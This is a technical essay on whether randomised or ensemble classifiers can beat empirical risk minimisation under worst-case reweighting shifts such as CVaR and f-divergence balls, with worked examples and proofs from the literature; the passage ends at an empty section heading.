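# Randomised and ensemble classifiers versus empirical risk minimisation under worst-case distribution shift

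## Error rates, shifted test data and ways of combining classifiers

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or a breed to a photograph of a dog. The usual way to obtain one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on a collection of labelled examples. Distributionally robust optimisation is an alternative for cases where future data may differ from that collection. Its user decides which differences to guard against, then chooses the rule with the lowest error under the worst of them. For a large and much studied family of differences, the two methods can choose the same rule if the choice is among single, deterministic classifiers. Researchers have therefore turned to combinations of several classifiers, including some that involve chance.

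### Average error and what it hides

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label. A deterministic classifier h always gives the same input the same label. Its 0-1 loss on an example is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise, and its average error p is the mean of that loss. A classifier that makes 10 mistakes on 100 examples has p = 0.1, or an accuracy of 90%.

The learner chooses from a base class, which is a set of deterministic classifiers such as all linear rules or all the functions one neural network can compute as its weights vary. The ERM classifier is the member of the base class with the lowest average error on the training data (if several tie, any of them will do). Hardly anyone minimises the 0-1 loss directly. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that it is neither convex nor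 continuous. Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute such as cross-entropy, and then measure the result with the 0-1 loss. We assume for now that the learner can find the true ERM classifier.

A classifier can have a low average error and still perform very badly for some people. Suppose 95% of a system's users belong to one group and 5% to another, and the classifier errs on 2% of the first group's inputs and 42% of the second's. Its average error is 4%. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives speech recognition as a real case, with high overall accuracy but systematically high error on minority accents. The paper also simulates what happens when users who encounter errors leave. Two groups start with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy, and the developer retrains by ERM on whoever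 remains. One group shrinks slightly by chance, the next ERM classifier favours the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group supplies almost no data.

If every example had a group label, the developer could compute the error in each group and work on reducing the highest error. Often the labels do not exist, because many services do not ask for demographic information and it may be unclear in advance which groups will need protection. This is the main reason to want a method that protects rare subpopulations without knowing who is in them.

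### Robust optimisation as a game

Distributionally robust optimisation treats the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a classifier h from the base class $\mathcal{H}$. The adversary sees it and picks a test distribution Q from an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of test distributions against which the learner wants protection. The learner then pays the error of h on Q:

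$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathrm{err}_Q(h).$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case error of h. The adversary represents the learner's ignorance of what the test data will look like, and need not be a real opponent. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore call the inner problem "nature's subproblem". They trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

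This guarantees that the learner's error will not exceed the worst-case error on any distribution in the ambiguity set. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) acknowledge that the guarantee does not promise an improvement over ERM on shifts milder than the worst one, and they regard the right choice of ambiguity set as an open question. In one simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the true decision boundary in the test data. The robustly trained classifiers had a higher mean loss than ERM on unrotated data but a much lower one after large rotations. However, they measured hinge loss, a surrogate for classification error, and a lower hinge loss does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

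### Balls of reweighted data

A common choice of ambiguity set lets the adversary reweight the existing data, up to some budget. Let r be the ratio Q/P, where P is the original distribution and Q is the reweighted one. With n training examples, each of original weight 1/n, the adversary multiplies the weight of example i by $r_i$. These factors cannot be negative, and they must average to 1 so that the new weights still sum to 1.

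To measure how far Q has moved from P, take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over the ratios. The result is the f-divergence of Q from P, and the f-divergence ball of radius ρ contains every reweighting that stays within the budget ρ:

$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(r)], \qquad \mathcal{U}_{f,\rho} = \{Q : D_f(Q\|P) \le \rho\}.$$

Two choices of f are common in the literature. The function f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the chi-squared divergence, which is half the variance of the weight factors. The function f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both belong to the Cressie–Read family, $f_k(t) = (t^k - kt + k - 1)/(k(k-1))$, with k = 2 for chi-squared and the limit k → 1 for KL.

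Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 equally weighted examples wrong, and the adversary doubles the weight of those 10. The other 90 must then shrink to 8/9 of their former weight. The classifier's error rises from 10% to 20%, and the shift requires a chi-squared radius of about 0.056 or a KL radius of about 0.044. Published chi-squared radii follow different conventions. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, include a factor of one half in the divergence, as do Duchi and Namkoong. Kuhn and colleagues and Hashimoto and colleagues leave it out, so the same shift would require a radius of about 0.111.

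The balls contain only reweightings of P. An event with probability zero under P keeps probability zero under every Q in the ball, so the adversary cannot introduce a new input, alter the pixels of an image or attach a label that never occurred with that input. But it can reweight each pair of input and label separately, and so can put more weight on examples just because this particular classifier gets them wrong. Hu and colleagues think this gives the adversary too much freedom, and partly blame it for the disappointing performance of robust training in classification.

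### CVaR: the worst fraction of the data

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that came into machine learning from finance, has a more tangible budget. CVaR at level α is the mean loss over the worst α fraction of the data. Equivalently, it is the worst-case error when the adversary may multiply no example's weight by more than 1/α. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, the main paper on randomised classifiers for this problem, write the second form as

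$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h) = \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i} w_i = 1,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example i.

If a classifier gets one of ten examples wrong and α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the data consists of the misclassified example and any other. Their losses are 1 and 0, so CVaR is 0.5. The cap on reweighting gives the same result. Each example starts with weight 0.1, which can grow at most fivefold, to 0.5. The adversary puts 0.5 on the misclassified example and must put the other 0.5 on correctly classified ones, so the weighted error is 0.5, compared with an average error of 0.1. At α = 1 the cap allows no reweighting, and CVaR equals the average error. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the loss on the single worst example.

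One popular formula for CVaR goes wrong in exactly this setting. Curi, Levy and colleagues, in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, give the weight-cap form but also define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above its 1 − α quantile. That works for losses with a continuous distribution. In the example just given, the 0.8 quantile of the losses is 0, all ten losses are at or above 0, and the formula returns 0.1 instead of 0.5. For 0-1 losses the weight cap is the safe definition. So is a third expression, the minimum over a threshold η of

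$$\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)],$$

which at its minimum, η = 0, gives 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

CVaR is also a limiting case of the divergence balls. The Rényi divergence of order k is

$$D_k(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{k-1}\log \mathbb{E}_P[r^k].$$

For a fixed order k > 1, bounding the Rényi divergence is equivalent to bounding the mean of $r^k$. A Cressie–Read ball of order k bounds the same mean, so the two families contain the same balls under different radii. If the Rényi radius is fixed at log(1/α), the mean of $r^k$, raised to the power 1/(k − 1), can be at most 1/α. As k grows, the largest ratio increasingly dominates the mean, and the bounded quantity tends to that ratio. In the limit, no weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/α, which is the CVaR cap.

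Duchi and Namkoong show that a distribution obeys this cap exactly when it could be a subpopulation making up at least a fraction α of the original data. So CVaR at level 0.05 covers the 5% group in the earlier example, and every other possible group of that size, without anyone having to identify the members. This gives the ordering in *DORO* (2021), where the highest error over a list of groups is at most CVaR if no group is smaller than α, and CVaR is at most the worst-case error over a sufficiently large chi-squared ball.

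These bounds can be very loose. Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-squared radius of (1/α − 1)², where α is the share of the smallest group and the divergence is defined without the factor of one half. For a group of 10% this radius is 81, but 9 is enough, because factors that average 1 and never exceed 10 have a mean square of at most 10 and therefore a variance of at most 9. The CVaR bound is tighter, but it is still only an upper bound, and Zhai and colleagues warn that the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest error on its worst group.

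### Three things called an ensemble

Suppose the learner has several classifiers from the base class, each with a weight. The learner can combine them into one prediction in at least three ways, and the word "ensemble" is used for all of them.

For each prediction, a random-draw ensemble draws one member, using the weights as probabilities, and returns that member's label. The theoretical literature calls this a Gibbs classifier, and *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) notes that it can give different answers to the same input. Its expected loss on an example is the probability of drawing a member that errs, which can be any number between 0 and 1, whereas a deterministic classifier's loss is either 0 or 1.

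A majority vote combines the predictions of all members and outputs the label with the most total weight. It is deterministic, given a rule for ties. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) defines both the Gibbs classifier and the majority vote, and uses the word "ensemble" only for the vote. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), people rarely use the Gibbs classifier directly at prediction time and tend to aggregate the members' predictions instead.

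Score averaging combines the members' numerical outputs before assigning a label. It is closely related to voting, which *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) writes as a weighted sum of outputs. When the outputs are labels of +1 and −1, the sign of the sum is the weighted majority vote. When they are graded scores, one member with a large score can outweigh two with small scores of the opposite sign.

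Drawing a member at random, taking a majority vote and averaging scores can give three different error rates on the same example. Suppose there are two possible labels, and three equally weighted members give the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. Each member predicts the label it rates above one half, so two of the three are wrong. The random draw then errs with probability 2/3, and the majority vote is wrong. The average score for the correct label is 0.6, so score averaging gets the example right.

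Zhai and colleagues use "ensemble model" for the random draw. They define it as a system that samples one base model according to the weights at prediction time and predicts with that model alone. This is easy to miss because they also describe the model as "a linear combination of all the base models" and speak of the average of several models. Their formula for the ensemble's CVaR averages the members' losses on each example, not their outputs, so a result about the random draw does not automatically apply to a vote among the same members.

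Hu and colleagues proved that, for f-divergence balls, no deterministic classifier in the base class has a lower worst-case error than the ERM classifier. Zhai and colleagues proved the same for CVaR, and also found that choosing a classifier at random sometimes gives a lower worst-case error. Majority votes and score averages are deterministic, but they may lie outside the base class, and these results don't cover them when they do. Which of random choice, majority vote and score averaging, if any, has a lower worst-case error than the ERM classifier, and under what conditions on the members, the ambiguity set and the adversary's knowledge of the random choice?

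## Why the classifier with the fewest errors is already optimal against reweighting

A deterministic classifier gets each example either right or wrong. An adversary who can only reweight examples can therefore raise the error only by moving weight from the examples the classifier gets right to those it gets wrong. The worst-case error depends on the adversary's budget and the average error, which is the initial weight on the wrong examples, but not on which examples are wrong. So a classifier with fewer errors never has a higher worst-case error than one with more. Since the ERM classifier has the fewest errors in the base class, no other deterministic classifier in that class has a lower worst-case error.

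### The two results

Write $p_h$ for the average error of a classifier h, and W(h) for its worst-case error over an f-divergence ball of radius ρ > 0. Theorem 1 of Hu and colleagues holds for any two classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$ under the 0-1 loss:

$$\text{if } W(h_1) < 1: \quad W(h_1) < W(h_2) \iff p_{h_1} < p_{h_2};$$

$$\text{if } W(h_1) = 1: \quad p_{h_1} \le p_{h_2} \implies W(h_2) = 1.$$

Average error and worst-case error rank classifiers in the same order as long as the worst-case error is below 1. Once a classifier's worst-case error reaches 1, every classifier with at least as many errors also has a worst-case error of 1, so worst-case error no longer distinguishes between them. Both results also hold on the training sample, with sample averages in place of expectations. The ERM classifier therefore minimises the worst-case error on the training data, and if that minimum is below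 1, only ERM classifiers attain it.

A developer who tunes a model's settings by its worst-case 0-1 error will therefore choose the settings that give the fewest errors on unshifted data, so calculating the worst-case error is unnecessary. Hu and colleagues left it out of their table of results for this reason.

Zhai and colleagues proved the counterpart for CVaR as their Proposition 1. If the base class contains only deterministic classifiers, no member has a lower CVaR than an ERM classifier. If, in addition, the lowest average error in the class is below α, the classifiers with the lowest CVaR are exactly the ERM classifiers. The extra condition is the same as before, because the CVaR of a deterministic classifier reaches 1 when its average error reaches α. (The printed proof has a small slip. It gives every classifier in the class a CVaR of p/α once the lowest error is below α, which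 is true only of those with an error of at most α. The others have a CVaR of 1, which is still worse than the ERM classifier's, so the proposition stands.)

### Proof by averaging the weights

The shortest proof for f-divergence balls is the event-inflation argument of Aigner-Horev and colleagues. It relies on a fact they trace to work on chance constraints, which require an event to be unlikely under every distribution in an ambiguity set. Jiang and Guan showed in 2016 that the highest probability an adversary can give to an event depends only on the event's original probability. Here, the event is a classification error.

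Let A be the set of examples that h gets wrong, so that P(A) = p, and assume 0 < p < 1. Given any permitted reweighting with weight factors r, we can replace each example's factor by the average factor over its set, either A or the complement of A. The new factors are still non-negative and average to 1. The total weight on A, which is the error of h under the reweighting, does not change. Because f is convex, Jensen's inequality ensures that averaging within each set cannot increase the mean of f(r), so the divergence stays the same or decreases.

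In the earlier example of 10 errors among 100, doubling the weight of all ten raised the error to 20% and required a chi-squared radius of about 0.056. If the adversary instead triples the weight of five of them and leaves the weight of the other five unchanged, the error is still 20%, but the required radius is about 0.106. The adversary gains nothing by weighting some errors more than others.

We therefore need to consider only reweightings with two factors, one for errors and one for correct examples. If the error after reweighting is q, the factors must be q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the divergence is

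$$d(q, p) = p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right).$$

The worst-case error is the largest q the adversary can afford:

$$W(h) = \sup\{\, q \in [p, 1] : d(q, p) \le \rho \,\}.$$

The right-hand side depends on h only through p. The function from p to the worst-case error is the inflation map. It maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so reweighting doesn't change the error of a classifier that is always right or always wrong.

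It remains to show that the map never falls. Hu and colleagues do this with a page of algebra, but a shorter argument also works. Suppose the adversary can raise the error of a first classifier from p to q, and a second classifier has a higher average error p′. If p′ is already at least q, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise p′ lies between p and q, some fraction t of the way along. For fixed q, the divergence d(q, p) is convex in p, and it is zero when p = q. So

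$$d(q, p') \le (1-t)\,d(q, p) + t\,d(q, q) = (1-t)\,d(q, p) \le (1-t)\,\rho.$$

The adversary can thus raise the second classifier's error to q with some of the budget left over. If q is below 1, the adversary can use the remainder to raise that error further, so the second classifier ends up strictly worse. (If p′ was already at least q, the whole budget is left, and the same conclusion follows.) If q is 1, both classifiers have error 1. These two cases are the two parts of Theorem 1.

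The averaging step also works for CVaR, because if no factor exceeds 1/α, no average of factors does either. The error factor q/p is therefore at most 1/α, and the worst-case error is the smaller of p/α and 1.

### How much the error grows

Each budget gives its own inflation map. For CVaR at level α it is

$$W = \min(1,\; p/\alpha).$$

For the chi-squared ball with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the two-factor divergence simplifies to (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to ρ and solving for q gives

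$$W = p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)} \quad \text{for } p < \frac{1}{1+2\rho},$$

and W = 1 for any larger p. Hu and colleagues define the divergence without the factor of one half, so their radius is 2ρ in this notation. The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a 0-1 loss with mean p, so the worst-case error is the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. For most losses, two models with the same mean can have different standard deviations, and a robust criterion can then favour the steadier one. With the 0-1 loss that cannot happen, because the mean fixes the standard deviation.

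For the KL ball there is no closed formula. The worst-case error is the q above p that solves

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \rho,$$

as long as p is below $e^{-\rho}$, and it is 1 from there on.

| Average error | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.5 | KL, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 10.9% | 22.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 26.8% | 37.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 40% | 49.5% |
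| 20% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 66.1% |
| 30% | 60% | 100% | 75.8% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Reaches 100% at | 50% | 10% | 50% | 60.7% |

Every column rises or stays level from top to bottom, as the theorem predicts, but the columns rise at quite different rates. CVaR at level 0.5 and the chi-squared ball of radius 0.5 both reach a worst-case error of 100% when the average error is 50%. When the average error is 10%, the worst-case error is 20% for CVaR and 40% for the chi-squared ball. This is because the CVaR adversary can at most double any weight, while the chi-squared adversary can quadruple the weight of the errors when they make up only 10% of the data.

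Reweighting increases the error rate by the largest factor when errors are rare. Under the chi-squared ball of radius 0.5, cutting the average error from 1% to 0.5% lowers the worst-case error by 3.4 percentage points, while a cut from 20% to 19.5% lowers it by only 0.9. The effect is more extreme under KL. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that, as the average error p shrinks, the worst-case error over a KL ball falls only like ρ/log(1/p), whereas over a chi-squared ball it falls like the square root of p. For a classifier that is wrong once in a million cases, a radius of 0.5 gives a worst-case error of about 0.1% under chi-squared and about 5% under KL. The steep change in worst-case error near p = 0 also affects how much data a learner needs.

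### Saturation

An inflation map saturates where it reaches 1. At that point the adversary can move all the weight onto the classifier's errors, and further errors make no difference. For CVaR at level 0.1, a classifier that errs on 10% of examples and one that errs on 45% both have a worst-case error of 1. For the Cressie–Read divergence of order k > 1, Aigner-Horev and colleagues give the saturation point as

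$$p_c = \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{-1/(k-1)},$$

which is 1/(1 + 2ρ) for chi-squared.

Saturation explains why the two results show that ERM classifiers are optimal, but not always that they are the only optimal ones. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, notes that a classifier can minimise CVaR without minimising the average error, depending on the base class and the level. If the ERM classifier's average error is below the saturation point, every classifier with more errors has a strictly higher worst-case error, so only ERM classifiers are optimal. If the ERM classifier's average error is at or above the saturation point, so is that of every other classifier, and all classifiers in the base class are optimal, including the one with the most errors. The robust criterion therefore never prefers another classifier to the ERM classifier.

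The second case is easy to reach by accident. At the radius of 81 that Hashimoto and colleagues would use for a group of 10%, the worst-case 0-1 error saturates at 100% once the average error reaches 1/82, or about 1.2%. A classifier with 98% accuracy is past this point, so the bound gives no information about its error on the group. The smaller sufficient radius of 9 saturates at an average error of 10%, the same point as CVaR at level 0.1. In general, protecting smaller groups requires a larger radius or a smaller α, which lowers the average error at which the criterion stops distinguishing between classifiers.

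Ties can also occur at zero error. A large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly, so its average and worst-case errors on those data are both 0. All networks that fit the data perfectly are therefore tied on both measures, even if they treat new examples differently. Zhai and colleagues credit this observation to Sagawa and colleagues.

### Other criteria with the same defect

Holland shows that the ERM classifier also minimises most alternatives to CVaR and f-divergence risk, for the same reason. The 0-1 loss of a deterministic classifier is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so p determines its whole distribution. Any criterion computed from the distribution of losses is then a function of p, and if that function never decreases as p grows, the ERM classifier minimises it. Holland calls this "criterion collapse".

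Transforming the 0-1 loss with a function g before averaging, to penalise errors more heavily, gives g(0) + p(g(1) − g(0)), where p is the error rate. This is linear in p, so the ERM classifier minimises it whenever g(1) > g(0). The tilted risk, another popular criterion, takes the logarithm of the average exponential of the loss. It rises strictly with p, so it has the same minimisers as the average error and never saturates. Quantiles also depend only on p, but much more coarsely. The 0.9 quantile of the 0-1 loss is 0 if the classifier errs on at most 10% of examples and 1 otherwise, so it only distinguishes classifiers that meet this threshold from those that don't.

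Criteria that can fall as losses rise behave differently, but not in a useful way. For example, the variance of the 0-1 loss at error rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and returns to 0 at p = 1. Minimising it selects either the classifier with the fewest errors or the one with the most.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes a deterministic classifier, the 0-1 loss, a fixed base class, and an adversary who can reweight each labelled example separately, and each of these assumptions can fail.

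A deterministic classifier is either right or wrong on each example, so its average error determines its worst-case error. An ensemble that picks a classifier at random can have fractional expected losses, so its average error doesn't determine its worst case. At the extreme, an ensemble might err with probability 0.1 on every example. Reweighting can't change its error, but can raise the error of a deterministic classifier with the same average from 10% to 40% under the chi-squared ball of radius 0.5.

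This result depends on the 0-1 loss, which treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed disease has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. In 100 cases, one classifier raises 10 false alarms and another misses two diseases. Both have a mean loss of 0.1, but the first has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.05 and the second has a CVaR of 2. Mean loss and CVaR can also rank models differently in regression, where the losses are graded, and Hu and colleagues accept that robust training may improve robustness there. Surrogate losses also take many values, so training with them needs a separate analysis.

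The ERM classifier is optimal only within the base class, so adding a classifier with fewer errors can lower the worst-case error. A majority vote that lies outside the base class can do this. Because a vote is deterministic, it has the same inflation map from average to worst-case error as any single classifier. Below saturation, its worst-case error is therefore lower than the ERM classifier's exactly when its average error is lower. For example, under a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5, an ERM classifier with an average error of 10% has a worst-case error of 40%, while a vote with an average error of 8% has a worst-case error of about 35%.

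The proof uses free reweighting at the averaging step, which assumes that the averaged weights are themselves permitted. Hu and colleagues note that all their proofs rely on this freedom. If the adversary must instead give the same weight to all examples from one hospital, for example, averaging the weights over the errors would usually break that rule, and the proof fails. Two classifiers with the same average error can then have different worst-case errors, depending on how their mistakes are spread across hospitals.

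The classifier with the fewest errors may not be optimal if the adversary can reweight only inputs, rather than labelled examples. For example, half of all inputs might have noisy labels, with the likelier label correct 60% of the time, while the other half have clean ones. Classifier A predicts the likelier label on the noisy half but errs on a tenth of the clean half, so its average error is 25%. Classifier B predicts the less likely label throughout the noisy half and is otherwise correct, so its average error is 30%. If the adversary can concentrate on any 5% of inputs, without changing how often each label occurs at a given input, A's error rises to 100% because the adversary can select the clean inputs it gets wrong. B's error rises only to 60%, so B is more robust despite its higher average error. An adversary who could also select among the labels would raise both errors to 100%,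 and A would again be optimal, tied with B.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) illustrates a similar point about noise with a regression example. The line fitted by ERM has higher loss on inputs below zero than on those above. Robust training over labelled pairs concentrates on noisy examples, most of them above zero, while robust training over inputs alone finds a line that fits both sides. If each input has only one possible label, as Zhai and colleagues assume, reweighting inputs is equivalent to reweighting labelled examples, and the ERM classifier remains optimal.

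### Does this make robust training pointless?

Zhai and colleagues call their proposition "a very pessimistic result", and it is for the evaluation they consider. No robust training method can beat exact ERM when the final test is the 0-1 error under the worst reweighting of single examples and the method must return one deterministic classifier from a given class. A paper that reports an improvement over ERM in this setting has found a classifier with a lower average error, or has compared its method with an ERM classifier that was not optimal.

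A classifier can be optimal in this sense and still have a high error. An ERM classifier with an average error of 10%, for example, can have an error of 40% after a moderate shift. The theorem only guarantees that no other classifier in the base class has a lower worst-case error.

The ERM classifier is also not necessarily best for the groups that motivated robust training. The earlier classifier, with an average error of 4%, errs on 42% of a group making up 5% of users. Its CVaR at level 0.05 is 80%. A second classifier errs on 5% of that group and 5% of everyone else, so its average error is 5% and its CVaR is 100%. The first classifier has the lower CVaR, even though its error on the smaller group is more than eight times as high. The CVaR values are upper bounds on the group errors, but they are far too loose to compare the two classifiers.

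As a defender of CVaR could point out, the second classifier really is worse for some 5% of the data, namely the 5% made up entirely of its mistakes. Whether this matters depends on what shifts we expect. The adversary looks at the classifier and then assembles a population out of its errors, whereas a change in the mix of accents, hospitals or countries does not usually select people by whether a particular model fails on them. For most applications, then, I read the theorem as a reason to doubt the ambiguity set, not as a reason to be content with ERM. Hu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and propose shifting the weights of whole groups. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that smoothness assumptions might tighten their bound.

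## Smooth training losses and finite samples

The ERM classifier is optimal against reweighting if the learner minimises the 0-1 loss exactly and the adversary reweights the same data. In practice, developers minimise a surrogate loss. Two classifiers with the same average surrogate loss can have different worst-case losses, so robust training and ERM can return different classifiers. Developers also have only a sample, while the shifts they want to guard against are shifts of the whole population.

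### Robust training over all possible functions

In binary classification, a model usually gives each input a score and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the score's sign. The score times the correct label is the margin m, which is positive when the prediction is right. Several surrogates depend only on the margin, including the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) and the exponential loss e^(−m). A surrogate is classification-calibrated if minimising its average, with no restriction on the scoring function, gives the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most likely label for every input. A convex function of the margin is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at m = 0.

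Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues extends this property to robust training, which minimises the worst-case surrogate loss over an f-divergence ball. It assumes that f is differentiable, the data distribution is known, the learner may choose any function, and the surrogate is calibrated and treats the labels symmetrically. Any minimiser then makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier of the unshifted distribution, except possibly on inputs to which the adversary gives zero weight. At least one minimiser agrees with the Bayes classifier on those inputs too. KL balls have no such inputs, because the adversary's weight on an example with loss ℓ is proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), for some positive γ, and so is never zero.

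The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the label +1 has probability 70% at some input, but the robust solution predicts −1. This can happen only if the adversary has given −1 more weight than +1. But a model that predicts −1 has a larger loss on +1, so the adversary has shifted weight towards the label with the smaller loss. Moving a little weight back to +1 would raise the expected loss and, because f is convex, would need no extra budget. The adversary's reweighting was therefore not the worst one.

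Robust training can still change the scores. Suppose the likelier label has probability 70% at every input. ERM with the logistic loss gives that label a score of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a chi-squared radius of 0.02, the adversary can raise the share of unlikely labels from 30% to 39%, and the robust score falls to 0.44. The predictions are the same but less confident. Once the radius reaches 0.095, the adversary can make both labels equally likely everywhere, and the only robust solution gives every input a score of zero, which predicts neither label. The published proof does not address such ties, so it is safer to read the theorem as a claim that robust training never gives the less likely label the higher score.

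### Robust training as ERM with a steeper loss

No real learner can choose among all functions. For limited classes, Hu and colleagues compare the slopes of losses. Write s for the score. A loss is steeper than another loss ℓ if

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial s} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s},$$

where the factor h is non-negative, is not constant, and never decreases as ℓ grows. A steeper loss thus pays relatively more attention to examples that the model already gets badly wrong.

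The exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss. As the margin m grows, the logistic loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) and the exponential loss at a rate of e^(−m). The second rate is 1 + e^(−m) times the first, and this factor equals e^ℓ, where ℓ is the logistic loss.

| Margin | Logistic loss | Slope of logistic loss | Slope of exponential loss | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
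| 3 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 148 | 149 |

In training, the magnitude of the loss's slope at an example's margin determines that example's weight in the gradient. An example with a margin of −5 gets about twice the weight of one on the decision boundary under the logistic loss, and about 148 times the weight under the exponential loss.

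Theorem 3 shows that every stationary point of robust training with a loss ℓ, where the gradient of the objective is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of a weighted average, with the weights held at the adversary's best choice. These weights never decrease as the loss rises, because otherwise the adversary could swap the weights of two examples and gain without penalty. The weight is therefore a function of the loss that can serve as h. The theorem applies to any model with a single numerical output, including deep networks. For linear models with a convex loss, stationary points are global minima, so the robust solution and the ERM solution with the steeper loss coincide.

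The type of ball determines the form of the steeper loss. For a KL ball, h is proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius and the data. If the original loss is logistic and γ happens to be 1, then h is proportional to e^ℓ, and robust training amounts to ERM with the exponential loss. For a Cressie–Read ball of order k, Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, write the worst-case loss as

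$$\min_{\eta}\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*} + \eta, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

where c is a constant that grows with the radius. For a fixed threshold η, minimising this expression over models is equivalent to minimising the average of the excess loss above η, raised to the power k\*. The chi-squared ball (k = 2) squares the excess. Orders closer to 1 raise it to higher powers, and CVaR, the limit of large k, leaves it unchanged. Neither γ nor η is known before training, so a developer cannot usually write down the equivalent steeper loss in advance.

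The steeper loss is calibrated if the original loss is convex and calibrated and h is positive at a margin of zero. The condition on h always holds for KL but can fail for CVaR. If a model misclassifies more than a fraction α of the data, its worst α fraction consists entirely of errors, and examples on the decision boundary get no weight. The calibration guarantee therefore fails where the worst-case 0-1 error has saturated.

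### Outliers and limited classes

A steeper loss can make a single outlier cause many more errors. Suppose a model gives the input x the score x + b, predicts positive when the score is above zero, and learns only b. The data contain 50 positive examples at x = 2, 49 negative examples at x = −2 and one positive example at x = −6, perhaps a labelling mistake. ERM with the logistic loss gives b = 0.11 and misclassifies only the outlier. With the exponential loss, b = 2.06, which raises the scores of all the negative examples just above zero. The model then misclassifies those 49 examples as well as the outlier, or 50 of the 100 examples.

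Robust training with the logistic loss gives the same b = 2.06 if the ambiguity set is a KL ball with a radius of about 0.66. The adversary then puts about a quarter of the weight on the outlier. The robust solution is better than ERM on the objective it was trained to minimise, with a worst-case logistic loss over the ball of 1.38 instead of 1.68. But its worst-case 0-1 error is over 99%, compared with 27% for the ERM solution.

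Hu and colleagues saw a milder version of this on real data. They trained linear models with the cross-entropy loss on eight datasets, regrouped the classes of four of them to make further tasks, and used a KL radius of 0.5 for robust training. In all twelve comparisons, robust training had a higher mean 0-1 error than ERM on unshifted test data, though sometimes only slightly. The error was 15.4% instead of 15.3% on an income dataset, and 28.0% instead of 17.5% on a letter-recognition task. On a satellite-image task, average errors of 25.2% for ERM and 30.8% for robust training become worst-case errors of about 73% and 79% under the inflation map. Robust training did have the lowest worst-case surrogate loss. The researchers suggest that sensitivity to outliers may explain the higher errors, but they did not test this separately.

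A steeper loss can also reduce the number of errors. Suppose the same model is trained on 99 negative examples at x = −5 and one positive example at x = 0. Any b between 0 and 5 classifies them all correctly. Minimising the logistic loss gives b = −0.2, which misclassifies the positive example because the negative examples outweigh it. Minimising the exponential loss gives b = 0.2, which makes no errors, and robust logistic training with a KL radius of about 0.0025 gives the same result.

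For limited classes, Theorem 3 does not determine whether robust training or ordinary surrogate training will make fewer errors. Both minimise a surrogate, and calibration guarantees that this yields the Bayes classifier only when the class is rich enough to contain a suitable function. Robust training can therefore beat logistic ERM on worst-case 0-1 error, but only by making fewer errors on average. A developer could also try to reduce average error by using other surrogates or removing the outliers.

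### Networks that fit every training example

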